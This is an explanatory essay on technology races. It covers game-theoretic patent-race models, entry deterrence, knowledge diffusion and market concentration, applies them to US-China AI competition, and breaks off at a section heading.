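# Technology races: how early leaders deter entrants and how the spread of know-how brings rivals back

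## What makes competition over a technology a race?

A technology race is a competition in which being first to a capability earns much more than being second. Firms have raced for patents on drugs and chips. States raced for the atomic bomb and the Moon, and many companies and governments now describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race. Economists have modelled such contests since about 1980, and two opposing forces recur in their models. An early lead can discourage newcomers from trying, while knowledge leaks to those behind and brings them back into the competition.

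Competition over a technology becomes a race when the first inventor earns a large premium, so that a competitor's reward jumps at the date of discovery, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues observed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 90. A firm that raises its chance of coming first by ten percentage points, by hiring more engineers or skipping some tests, gains 1 on average, a tenth of the difference. If second place is worth only 10, the same effort gains 9. The value of hurrying therefore depends on the gap between the prizes, not on the size of the first prize alone. In ordinary competition the gap is small. A bakery that opens in June instead of May, for example, loses little more than a month's sales. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) expresses the same idea as a single variable, the winner's advantage,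 which runs from 0 (coming first brings nothing extra) to 1 (the winner takes all).

Progress also has to accumulate. In several early models, a firm's past research did not affect its current chance of discovery, so no firm could pull ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues did not consider such a contest a race. In their model, experience raises a firm's hazard rate, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery, given that it has not made it yet. The firm with more experience is ahead, though it can still lose through bad luck.

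Technology races differ from arms races, though people often confuse the two. In an arms race, each side's stock of weapons matters relative to its rival's, so ten more warships help a navy only if the rival navy does not also build ten, and the race may have no end point. Michael Wallace (1979) defined an arms race as two or more comparable states pushing each other's military budgets up at abnormal rates, above 10 percent a year in real terms compared with the usual 4 or 5 percent. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied that test to military AI and concluded that it did not qualify, since American defence research on AI came to about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that states can be in a technology race to adopt it without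 being in an arms race. This argument has held up better than the spending figure, which is now old.

Scholars disagree about whether a technology race needs a finish line. The space race had one in the Moon landing. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI has none and that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards, so "race" is the wrong word. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes perpetual races, in which competitors try to stay ahead of one another rather than reach an endpoint. They still have an incentive to hurry as long as being ahead benefits them.

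The claim that the rewards for leading are small is more damaging. If followers can copy cheaply and customers switch at once, second place is worth nearly as much as first, and AI development is ordinary competition rather than a race. Askell and colleagues accept that this may be so, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for clearer regulation. But AI systems might speed up research on their own successors, in which case a small lead could compound. Whether AI is a race in the strict sense is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a chatbot market and a capability with military uses. Expectations also matter, because competitors who believe in a large prize will hurry whether or not it exists.

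### Measuring a lead

The leader is the competitor furthest ahead at a given moment, and every competitor behind it is a follower. A follower leapfrogs the leader when it jumps past it to become the new favourite to win. An entrant is a firm or state that is deciding whether to join the race. The frontier is the most advanced level of the technology reached so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The visible frontier may trail the real one, because companies keep their newest systems internal for a while before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in its model of an AI race, in which rivals can observe a capability only after a deployment lag.

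Analysts measure a lead, the distance between leader and follower, in capability, months or cost, and these measures can give different results for the same two competitors. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had yet evaluated. CAISI (2026) scored its capability at 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied about two. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have seen. DeepSeek was ahead on cost, as its model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model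 closest to it in ability and price.

Even within one measure, the answer depends on the test. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a gap between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months. The two reports are compatible, because a few points near the top of a test can take anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year to gain.

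A lag in months also measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time, the number of months a leader could stand still before a follower drew level, is more useful for decisions about slowing down. The two numbers differ when the competitors move at different speeds. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated that the length of task models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, an open model that manages tasks half as long as the leader's has a lag of 5.5 months, but open models would catch up in 3.9 months if the leader stood still.

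### Keeping newcomers out

An entrant compares what it expects to earn in the race with the cost of entering. Much of that cost is sunk, meaning the entrant cannot recover it by leaving. For example, a company that leaves can resell its office building but cannot recover the wages it paid engineers for months of work on a failed design.

An entry barrier is a cost or obstacle that entrants face and established firms do not, whatever its origin. *Barriers to Entry* (Carlton, 2005) reviews economists' decades of disagreement over the term. Joe Bain, who began the systematic study of the subject in 1956, counted large capital requirements as a barrier. George Stigler did not. On his view, if an established firm must spend a million dollars a year on its reputation and a newcomer could do the same, the two are on equal terms. The definition used here is close to Stigler's, so large capital requirements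 are not by themselves a barrier, but they can give an advantage to the firm that spends first. In Carlton's example, a firm builds a very large plant before anyone else has decided to enter. The firm cannot recover the money and will run the plant, so every later entrant has to take its output into account. Carlton would drop the concept of a barrier in most cases and ask instead how fast entry reduces profits, which is also the more useful question about a race.

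Entry deterrence is action a leader takes to make entry unprofitable for others. A barrier to entry, by contrast, can exist without anyone intending it, as when the only good site for a port already has a port on it. Deterrence works through expectations. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, pointed out that an established firm's earlier decisions influence what a prospective entrant expects to happen after it enters, and that the firm will try to exploit this. Preemption means moving early enough that rivals find it pointless to compete, and in some models a tiny head start is enough.

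Bain distinguished three outcomes. Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Strategic Investment*, restate them in terms of the cost of entry. Suppose a newcomer would earn 60 if it entered against a leader that had invested only for its own needs, and 40 against one that had built an oversized plant.

- If entry costs 70, entry is *blockaded*. The newcomer stays out even though the leader ignores it.
- If entry costs 50, the newcomer would come in against an inattentive leader but not against the oversized plant. Entry is *deterred*, provided that the plant costs the leader less than sharing the market would.
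- If entry costs 30, the newcomer comes in either way. The leader *accommodates* entry and chooses its investment to prepare for the competition that follows.

Blockaded and deterred entry look alike from outside, since both involve an incumbent and no newcomer. The absence of entrants is therefore weak evidence of deterrence. To show that a leader deterred anyone, an investigator has to find something the leader did that it would not have done without the threat of entry.

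### Diffusion and concentration

Know-how is the knowledge needed to build and run a technology, including practical skill that nobody has written down. Diffusion is the spread of know-how to those who lack it. How much a follower gains from diffusion depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand and use knowledge developed by others.

The use of a technology can spread much further than the know-how to build it. Airlines in almost every country fly jets that only a handful of companies can build. Open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, spread use along with part of the know-how. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how such models lower the cost of putting AI into factories, logistics networks and robots. However, none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla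 counted came with the full recipe for the training data. Some recipients also can't run the models they download. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, is about 1.56 terabytes according to Tom's Hardware, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 specialised chips.

Concentration is the degree to which few actors hold a market or a capability. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Albert Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study trade patterns, and Orris Herfindahl applied the index to the American steel industry in 1950, as ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024) recounts. With market shares *s* in percent, the formula is

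H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. Two equal firms give 50² + 50² = 5,000, and five equal firms give 5 × 20² = 2,000. A monopoly gives the maximum of 10,000, and a market of very many small firms comes close to zero. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), American competition authorities generally call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so even a market of five equal firms counts as highly concentrated. Because squaring gives large shares extra weight, one firm with 80 percent and four with 5 percent each give 6,500, more than two equal firms.

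The index depends on whether it counts use or revenue, so that choice needs care. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many AI models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, but closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue in mid-2025. Although the dates differ, the two measures would clearly give different pictures of who leads the market. A high index also doesn't prove that competition is weak, because fierce price competition can itself leave room for only a few firms, as Carlton notes, drawing on John Sutton's work.

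### When the competitors are states

A firm that loses a race can sue over a stolen design, and a patent office can decide who came first, but states have no such authority above them. Scharre compares this with financial markets, where regulators can halt trading when automated systems make prices spiral. Rival armies would have to agree on any such halt themselves.

The prize also changes, since a state competes largely for security. Robert Jervis's security dilemma, formulated in 1978, then applies, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Second place can therefore have negative value. In the arithmetic above, if first place is worth 100 and subordination to the winner is worth −50, raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth 15. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that such a race can breed fear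 of being overtaken and uncertainty about the balance of power, which may explain why no lead seems large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and finding that nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

States can also use force against their rivals. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state might prefer a pre-emptive strike to waiting if a rival is about to obtain a decisive weapon. (Economists use "preemption" to mean discouraging rivals without force.) The threat of force may also encourage restraint, and some proposals for cooperation between the United States and China rely on each side's ability to sabotage the other's projects.

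### A sequence to test

If early leads discourage entry but know-how still spreads, a technology race might have three stages. First, a few competitors move quickly and take the lead. Their lead then keeps others out for a time. Finally, know-how spreads and more rivals enter. If a market began with two leaders with equal shares and ended with five equal rivals, its Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index would fall from 5,000 to 2,000.

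This is a hypothesis, and it can fail at any step. Followers may copy so fast that no one keeps a lead after the sprint. Or the field may never widen, because the crucial skill stays within a few organizations or because each generation of the technology costs more than the last. In AI, CAISI (2025) reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were joining the leaders within China and among open-weight developers worldwide, while Epoch AI's overall frontier remained entirely American. So far, the field has widened behind the leaders, which could be the start of the third step or a permanent second tier.

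The timing of a race matters most for a technology that becomes dangerous as it improves. An early sprint may raise the risk of accidents at first and later leave a few actors in control. A slower start may leave more rivals close together when mistakes do the most harm.

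## Why can a small early lead end a race?

A small lead can end a race when the prize is too small to repay two competitors and the follower cannot get ahead. The follower can foresee that it will eventually give up, so it saves money by giving up now. Economists worked this out in the early 1980s, shortly after others had built models in which nobody could lead. Much of the later work is about how far the result holds when research is uncertain, secret or divided into steps.

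### Races without memory

Loury's 1979 model and Lee and Wilde's 1980 model treat research as a kind of lottery. A firm's hazard rate depends only on what it is doing now, a property statisticians call memorylessness. If the rate is 0.2 a year, the firm has about an 18 percent chance of making the discovery in the next twelve months, whether it opened its laboratory this morning or has worked for ten years without success.

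A head start is worthless under these conditions, so all the firms compete hard until somebody succeeds.

At the opposite extreme, models by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) and by Gilbert and Newbery (1982) assume that progress is certain, so a firm that starts a day earlier and works at the same speed finishes a day earlier. The rival can see this and never starts. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that luck, which is part of real research, isn't enough on its own to give the follower a reason to enter.

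### How a month's head start can be enough

In the first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, every firm pays the same cost per year, and no firm can work faster. A late starter's hazard rate therefore stays below the leader's as long as the leader keeps working.

A simplified numerical example shows why the follower leaves. Suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs 10 a year, and firms discount future money at 5 percent a year. A firm must learn for three years before it can make the discovery, and after that its hazard rate is 0.2. A firm with no rival would expect a profit of about 6.6 from entering. If two firms started together and both stayed to the end, each would expect to lose about 8.7, because each pays for three years of learning but wins only half the time.

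Now let one firm start a month before the other. The argument works backwards from a later date.

1. After about ten months, the leader has sunk ten months of costs and counts only those still to come. From then on it expects at least to break even if the rival never leaves, so it will stay whatever the rival does.
2. The follower is a month behind. Continuing against a leader that is certain to stay would cost it about 1.5 on average, so it quits.
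3. Both firms can work this out in the ninth month. The leader expects to be alone soon and stays. The follower would be paying for another month of research that it is about to abandon, so it quits in the ninth month instead.
4. The same reasoning applies in the eighth month, the seventh, and so on back to the start. The follower never enters.

A head start of one day would have the same effect. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. The leader can keep its rival out without building a plant or spending anything extra. It doesn't need much better odds either; if both firms in the example stayed, the follower would win about 49 percent of the time. The follower leaves because the race is not profitable for two firms and the leader will always have less reason to quit.

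The result assumes, among other things, that the prize is too small for both firms to expect a profit if both stay in the race. If the prize were 130 instead of 100, both would expect a small profit even with the rival present, and a month's lead would drive neither out. A race for a very large prize is therefore harder to preempt than a race for a modest one, if costs are the same.

Another assumption is that firms cannot bind themselves in advance. If the follower could commit irrevocably to staying until the end, the leader would leave instead. Fudenberg and colleagues exclude this by considering only threats that a firm would carry out when the time came (game theorists call the outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium). The firms must also know each other's costs. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that when firms don't know these costs, a follower may stay for a while in case the leader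 turns out to be less efficient, and the contest gradually selects the stronger firm.

### Leapfrogging

The backward argument fails if the follower can become the favourite. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, this can happen when research proceeds in stages or when firms see what a rival has done only after a delay.

Take stages first. Suppose a firm needs a breakthrough and then a finished design, and only the first finished design earns the prize of 100. Design work costs 10 a year and succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.2, with a discount rate of 0.05. A firm alone at the design stage gains 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 a year on average. That stream ends when the firm succeeds, so its value is the yearly gain divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate:

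10 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 40

If both firms have made the breakthrough, either of them can end the contest, and the stream is likely to stop sooner:

10 / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 22.2

Work on the breakthrough costs 8 a year and succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.3. While neither firm has succeeded, each can expect to gain 0.3 × 40 = 12 a year, even with its rival also trying. This is more than the cost of 8, so both compete. Once one firm has its breakthrough, the other can hope only for a shared design stage. Its expected gain drops to 0.3 × 22.2 = 6.7 a year, which is less than the cost, so it quits.

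One firm still ends up alone, but only after a real contest, and either firm could have won it.

In this example the breakthrough stage is memoryless, so a head start within it has no effect. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a case in which the chance of a breakthrough rises with experience. Depending on the numbers, the follower then quits at once, works until a certain date and quits, or stays to the end. The follower may quit partway through because only an early breakthrough would drive the leader out. Once the leader's hazard rate has passed 0.36, it would carry on even if the follower broke through (0.36 × 22.2 = 8, which covers its cost). From then on, a breakthrough is worth about 30 to the follower instead of 40, which may be too little to keep it in the race.

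Followers also stay in the race when firms observe each other's progress only after a delay. In another of their models, a firm is certain to make the discovery once it completes a fixed number of steps. In each period it can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends, so a follower can catch up before the leader has time to react.

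Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more total steps wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. If the follower knew that the leader would take one step, it would sprint by taking two, which would give it an even chance at 100 for a cost of 20. If it knew that the leader would sprint, it would quit. But if the leader knew that the follower would quit, it would take only one step. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium the leader sprints 60 percent of the time and the follower quits 76 percent of the time.

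A follower that is two or more steps behind always quits, and the leader then slows to the cheap pace. Raising the prize makes firms that are close together compete for longer, but it has no effect on a gap of two steps. If the firms start level with a long way to go, they begin with a burst of research that uses up, on average, the whole profit that the eventual winner will make. (The only cost of haste in this model is money, and nobody runs a shared risk of disaster.)

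How far a follower can fall behind and still stay in the race depends on how quickly firms can observe each other. If the observation delay halves, a follower has to be twice as close to stay in, and with instant observation any lead is decisive. Secrecy therefore keeps followers in the race, and a leader that can monitor its rivals closely can drive them out with a smaller lead.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, found that secrecy also affects when firms reveal their inventions. Each firm in their model keeps improving an invention and decides when to stop and patent it. If progress is public, each firm files early for fear that the other will file first, which makes the other file even earlier. Firms wait longer if progress is private, but they settle for less progress as time passes because the risk that a silent rival will file first keeps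 growing. When research is costly, stronger patents can make firms wait even longer, since they raise the value of one more improvement as well as that of the current version.

### How hard does a follower try?

Instead of quitting, a follower can stay in the race and spend less. Harris and Vickers modeled both responses. In their 1985 model, two firms take turns making costly steps toward a finish line, and once one firm is ahead, the other immediately quits. In their 1987 model, where nobody knows how long each step will take, the follower continues. It spends less than the leader and slows down as it falls further behind.

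Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-stage race. The leader works harder because success is worth more to a firm near the finish, and both firms speed up if the follower draws level. In the two-stage example above, a firm at the design stage wins the prize of 100 with its next success, while a firm still looking for its breakthrough gains at most a position worth 40. The leader has more to gain from an extra engineer, so it hires one, and the gap tends to grow. Economists call this increasing dominance. It implies that firms compete intensely for a short time at the start, and that whoever gets ahead then faces little threat for a long time.

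Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, doubted that real races look like this and cited the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera Genomics was the underdog when it challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, yet it had a draft sequence by 2000. The public project sped up sharply and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003.

To allow for such behaviour, Doraszelski let knowledge accumulate continuously instead of in steps. A firm's hazard rate *h* in this model depends on its current effort *u* and on its stock of knowledge *z*:

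h = λu + γz^ψ

The weights λ and γ set how much current effort and past research matter, respectively. If γ is zero, the model is memoryless. The exponent ψ determines whether each further unit of knowledge adds as much to the hazard rate as the one before (ψ = 1), less (ψ < 1) or more (ψ > 1). Knowledge can also decay, for example when experienced staff leave.

A firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it does little today, so it can relax in a way that a firm with a small stock cannot. Doraszelski solved the model by computer for 1,458 combinations of parameters and set aside the few percent that gave unreliable numerical results. In the half with ψ = 1, the follower always spent more than the leader and the gap in knowledge always narrowed. In the half with ψ = 2, where knowledge builds on itself, the follower outspent the leader at every point in only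 13 percent of cases. More often, it spent less at first and more once it had built up a fair amount of knowledge.

A follower can spend more than the leader and still be likely to lose. In one simulation with ψ = 1, the leader began with one and a half times the stock of knowledge at which both firms would eventually settle, and the follower began with none. The follower spent more throughout but won only about 28 percent of the time.

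Two features of Doraszelski's model favour the follower. First, a small amount of research costs almost nothing, so quitting saves very little, whereas a firm in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues must pay the full yearly cost or leave. Second, a firm can make the discovery from its existing knowledge without any new effort, so the leader can relax. Doraszelski acknowledged that if success required both knowledge and current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working and the pattern would shift back toward increasing dominance. A technology should therefore discourage followers more when firms need a large team just to stay in the race and each advance makes the next one easier than when a small group can work on it cheaply.

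### Do small leads end real races?

A firm that gives up early leaves little trace, which makes the theory hard to test. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found races by looking for losers in US patent office records. The office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm can file for the same invention without knowing it has already lost. An examiner will later reject the overlapping claims because they are not new. In April 2005, for example, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of monitoring nerve activity that affects the heart. Pacesetter filed a partly overlapping application eight months later and had to give up some of its claims.

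Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million examiners' documents for rejections of this kind. They estimated that 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races. The share was about 16 percent in computing and 5 percent in biotechnology. Many firms evidently continue until they have something to patent. If any small lead were enough to drive a rival out, the search would have found almost no races.

Their data also suggest why. Only 33 percent of the losers abandoned their applications, and the other 67 percent received a narrower patent. Coming second therefore still had some value, contrary to the winner-takes-all prize in most of the models. The 18 months of secrecy also matter, because they create the kind of delay that lets a follower stay in the race. Some of the firms may not have known they had a rival, so the rival's lead could not have discouraged them. The method also misses every race in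 which one side quit before filing, so it shows that small leads often fail to end races but gives no estimate of how often they succeed.

Losing did discourage some firms afterwards. Thompson and Kuhn compared winners and losers that filed within six months of each other, a gap so short that the order was close to random. Winners produced 14 percent more follow-on work, measured by later patents that cited the firm's own earlier one. The losers' later patents also resembled the contested invention less, which suggests that many moved to related ideas.

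This effect did not appear in the research spending or profits of the firm as a whole. Large companies run many projects at once and win about half of their close races, so a loss in one project tends to be offset by a win in another. A model in which each firm has a single project therefore describes a laboratory team, or a company that depends on one product, better than it describes a conglomerate.

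### Close followers and distant ones

Disk drives allow a more direct test, because a drive's storage density (the amount of data on each square inch of disk) shows how far a firm is behind the best. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that manufacturers trailing the leader innovated more, even after controlling for technological opportunity, access to finance and turnover among firms. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own computers or where there were many entrants. In both situations, a firm has less reason to watch any one rival.

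Lerner's result fits Doraszelski's model and an argument that Jennifer Reinganum made in 1983. In her argument, a leader that invents a better drive mostly replaces its own sales, while a follower that invents one takes sales from the leader. But followers may innovate more only because matching a known design is easier than improving on the best one, so the result does not prove that they try harder.

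Franco and Filson (2000), citing Lerner's work in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, report that firms close behind the leaders in the 1970s and 1980s tended to catch up, while those further back were more likely to leave the industry. This resembles the stepwise model of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a firm one step behind may keep competing but a firm two steps behind quits.

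Franco and Filson's data cover 192 manufacturers from 1977 to 1997. An otherwise average firm had an estimated 75 percent chance of surviving to the next year if its drives had a quarter of the best available density, and an 84 percent chance if they had three quarters. If those rates stayed constant, the first firm would have a 24 percent chance of surviving five years and the second about 42 percent. These exits were business failures, however, and a firm that runs out of money has not necessarily made a strategic decision to concede. The poor survival of distant followers is consistent with discouragement, but ordinary competition would also produce it.

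New generations of drives gave outsiders a chance to overtake the leaders. Manufacturers moved from 8-inch to 5.25-inch and eventually to 1.8-inch disks, and each smaller size first served a new kind of customer, such as makers of personal computers or portable machines. Franco and Filson found that the first firm to introduce each major new size was a start-up founded by former employees of an existing manufacturer. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which studies the same industry over the same years, reports that leaders stayed ahead within mature generations, while small firms that pioneered a new generation marketed their own products. A lead in disk drives protected a firm mainly until the next change of format, much as a lead in a two-stage race lasts until somebody makes the breakthrough.

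Studies of other industries mostly provide evidence against increasing dominance. Doraszelski cites Grabowski and Baxter (1973), who found that chemical firms raised their research spending when rivals did, and Khanna (1995), who found that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up after falling behind the frontier. There is little experimental support for discouragement. Thompson and Kuhn mention a 36-participant laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's multi-stage model, which gave the model only limited support.

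### Drug research

Economics textbooks often introduce patent races with two drug companies chasing one molecule. Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest?*, tested that picture with confidential records from ten large pharmaceutical firms. Cockburn described the design in *Risk and Return* (1999), a collection from Britain's Office of Health Economics. The records covered 20 years and about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, broken down into narrow programmes such as a single class of blood-pressure drug. They counted only patents that a firm had filed in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. They tracked the 100 most cited life-science papers each year to identify when a race might begin.

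Cockburn compared the racing hypothesis to the Klondike gold rush. It predicted that firms would all invest heavily in a field after a scientific discovery, and that each success would leave less for the others to find. Neither happened. The best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before, and rivals' spending had little or no influence once the researchers accounted for events that affected everyone. A firm whose competitors were 10 percent more productive than average was itself about 2 percent more productive, which Cockburn and Henderson took as evidence that firms learn from one another's results.

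The data show that each drug firm's spending was steady and unconnected to its rivals' spending. This counts against the idea that firms match each other's spending in a sprint, but it is weaker evidence about whether they discourage each other, as Cockburn recognised. Suppose a runner starts a 1,500-metre race 20 metres behind an equally good opponent who keeps looking back. The runner behind may reasonably give up, and then neither has to run fast. An observer would see the same pattern of two steady, unconnected paces. The study also covered only drug discovery, and firms may behave differently in clinical development, which comes later and is more expensive.

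In 1977 the American company Squibb patented captopril, the first oral ACE inhibitor (a type of blood-pressure drug). Squibb had clearly won the race, yet by the late 1990s at least 12 ACE inhibitors were on the market. The patent covered only one molecule, so rivals could sell different molecules that worked in the same way. Doctors also had reasons to want several, because patients respond differently to similar drugs. As Cockburn put it, drug research has numerous prizes, and a firm that loses one can keep its laboratory open and try for the next.

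## How does a front-runner keep new competitors out?

A front-runner may keep competitors out deliberately, for example by building a larger plant than it needs. It may also do so unintentionally, because experience has lowered its costs or because it owns something every competitor needs. The difference matters for policy because a regulator can forbid deliberate exclusion but can hardly order a firm not to improve.

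### Why a threat must be credible

The simplest threat is a price war. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, used an example to explain why this threat usually fails. The price of a good is 10 minus twice the total output. The only firm in the market pays 4 to make each unit, and it earns most by making 1.5 units and selling them at 7 per unit. A newcomer could make one unit, also for 4, after paying 1 to enter. The established firm warns that it will keep making 1.5 units even if the newcomer enters. If it did, the price would drop to 5 and the newcomer would make no profit.

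If the newcomer enters anyway, the established firm earns 1.5 by carrying out its threat. If it instead cuts its output to one unit, the price settles at 6 and the firm earns 2, so it cuts. The newcomer can work this out beforehand, so it ignores the warning and makes a profit of 1.

A sunk investment can keep the newcomer out. The firm spends 4 on machinery that can make two units at a cost of 2 each. If the newcomer then enters, the firm earns 4.5 by holding its output at 1.5 units but only 4 by cutting it to one. Fighting is now its best response, so the newcomer stays away. This works only if the firm can't return the machinery. If it could get a full refund, it would do better after entry to take back its 4 and share the market, and the newcomer would know that.

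Such an investment can exclude a rival and still be efficient. Customers in the example pay 6 whether the newcomer enters or the firm invests, but the combined gain to customers and firms rises from 5.5 with entry to 6.5 with the investment because production becomes cheaper. If the machinery cost a little more than 5, the firm would still buy it, but the combined gain would be lower than with entry.

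Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms can deter entry with capacity that they don't fully use, partly because they cannot undo the investment. Maskin (1999), in *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, pointed out that spare capacity has no deterrent effect if the leader would still leave it idle after a rival enters. It often would, because a firm that has to share its market usually wants to produce less. The conclusion depends on how firms compete. Deneckere and Faith (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, found that a leader may hold idle capacity when firms compete on price. The tactic seems uncommon in practice, at least in chemicals, where established firms across 38 product industries rarely built excess capacity to keep others out.

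### When deterrence pays

Even a credible commitment may cost more than it is worth. Dixit gave the newcomer a fixed cost of entry, and the following example does the same. The price is 100 minus total output, each unit costs 10 to make, and the leader commits to its output before the entrant decides. If the leader produces *q*, the entrant does best by producing half of what is left, (90 − *q*)/2. With an entry cost *F*, its profit is

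((90 − q) / 2)² − F

With no threat of entry, the leader would produce 45 units, sell them at 55 and earn 2,025. An entrant facing those 45 units would earn about 506 before its entry cost. If the leader lets it in, the leader still produces 45, the entrant adds 22.5, the price falls to 32.5 and the leader earns 1,012.5.

| Entry cost | Output needed to keep the entrant out | Leader's profit if it deters | Leader's profit if it shares | Result |
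|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 45 (no extra output) | 2,025 | not relevant | Entry is blockaded |
| 400 | 50 | 2,000 | 1,012.5 | Leader deters |
| 25 | 80 | 800 | 1,012.5 | Leader lets the entrant in |

When entry costs 400, the leader gives up 25 of its monopoly profit to deter an entrant and avoids the loss of about 1,000 that entry would cause. As entry gets cheaper, the leader has to produce more to keep the entrant out. At an entry cost of 100, it must produce 70 units and earns 1,400. Below about 43, it earns more by letting the entrant in, and its output drops from 77 units to 45.

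Anything that makes entry cheaper can therefore end deterrence, whether it is a leaked design, a government subsidy or a supplier that rents out equipment by the hour. The change may look sudden. The leader keeps the whole market while the entry cost falls from 400 to 43, and then a rival enters and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index drops from 10,000 to about 5,560. An observer who only counted competitors would not see this coming, but one who tracked the leader's profit would see it shrinking. Customers benefit before anyone enters. When the entry cost is 100, the leader charges 30, less than the 32.5 customers would pay if the two firms shared the market.

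The example depends on a commitment to output, which is harder to make than a commitment to build a plant. Suppose the leader has built a plant for 50 units and the whole cost of 10 per unit went into construction, so running it is free. An entrant arrives with 20 units. If the leader runs the plant at full capacity, the price is 30 and it takes in 1,500. Cutting back to 40 units raises the price to 40 and its revenue to 1,600, so it cuts back. The entrant then earns 600, which is more than its entry cost of 400, so the plant alone would not have kept it out.

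A front-runner can use contracts to help keep competitors out. Holt and Scheffman describe clauses in which buyers promise to stay with the established firm as long as it matches any lower offer. The firm then keeps its sales, and therefore its output, after a rival appears, but only until the contracts expire.

Uncertain demand weakens deterrence further. In a bad year the leader leaves part of its plant idle, which keeps the price up for the entrant too. In a good year both sell at a high price. An entrant that would just break even under steady demand therefore makes a profit on average. Maskin showed that the leader must build more capacity to keep it out, which makes letting it in more attractive. A leader in a young technology, where nobody knows how large the market will be, should find capacity a less reliable defence than a leader in cement would.

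To deter entrants, a leader's commitment must also be visible to them. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2016) modelled players who arrive one after another, observe earlier players' effort, and win with a probability equal to their share of total effort. Earlier players try harder and earn more because their visible effort discourages those who follow. But the followers cut back by less than the early players add, and five players moving in turn make more effort in total than 24 moving at once. Announcing a huge investment may therefore discourage latecomers and still speed up the race.

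### Learning by doing

Many manufacturers' unit costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time their cumulative output doubles. If the reduction is 20 percent and the thousandth unit costs 100, the eight-thousandth costs about 51, because output has doubled three times (100 × 0.8³). A leader at that point can sell at 60 and make a profit. An entrant that learns at the same rate loses money at that price on every unit until about its 4,900th. Those early losses are a sunk cost of entry, even if the leader has never thought about entrants.

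*Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) models the disadvantage newcomers face. In the model, every newcomer starts at the lowest level of technology and may have to pay more to enter if its rival is more advanced.

A learning advantage is mostly a by-product of efficiency. It becomes strategic when the leader sells below its current cost to gain experience faster. Holt and Scheffman note that a dominant firm may want to cut its price and expand when learning lowers its costs. The price cut can be both a sensible investment and an attack on rivals, so the motives are hard to separate. Lower costs also make later threats more credible, as the machinery did in their example. The advantage depends on the experience staying inside the firm.

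### Buying what a rival would need

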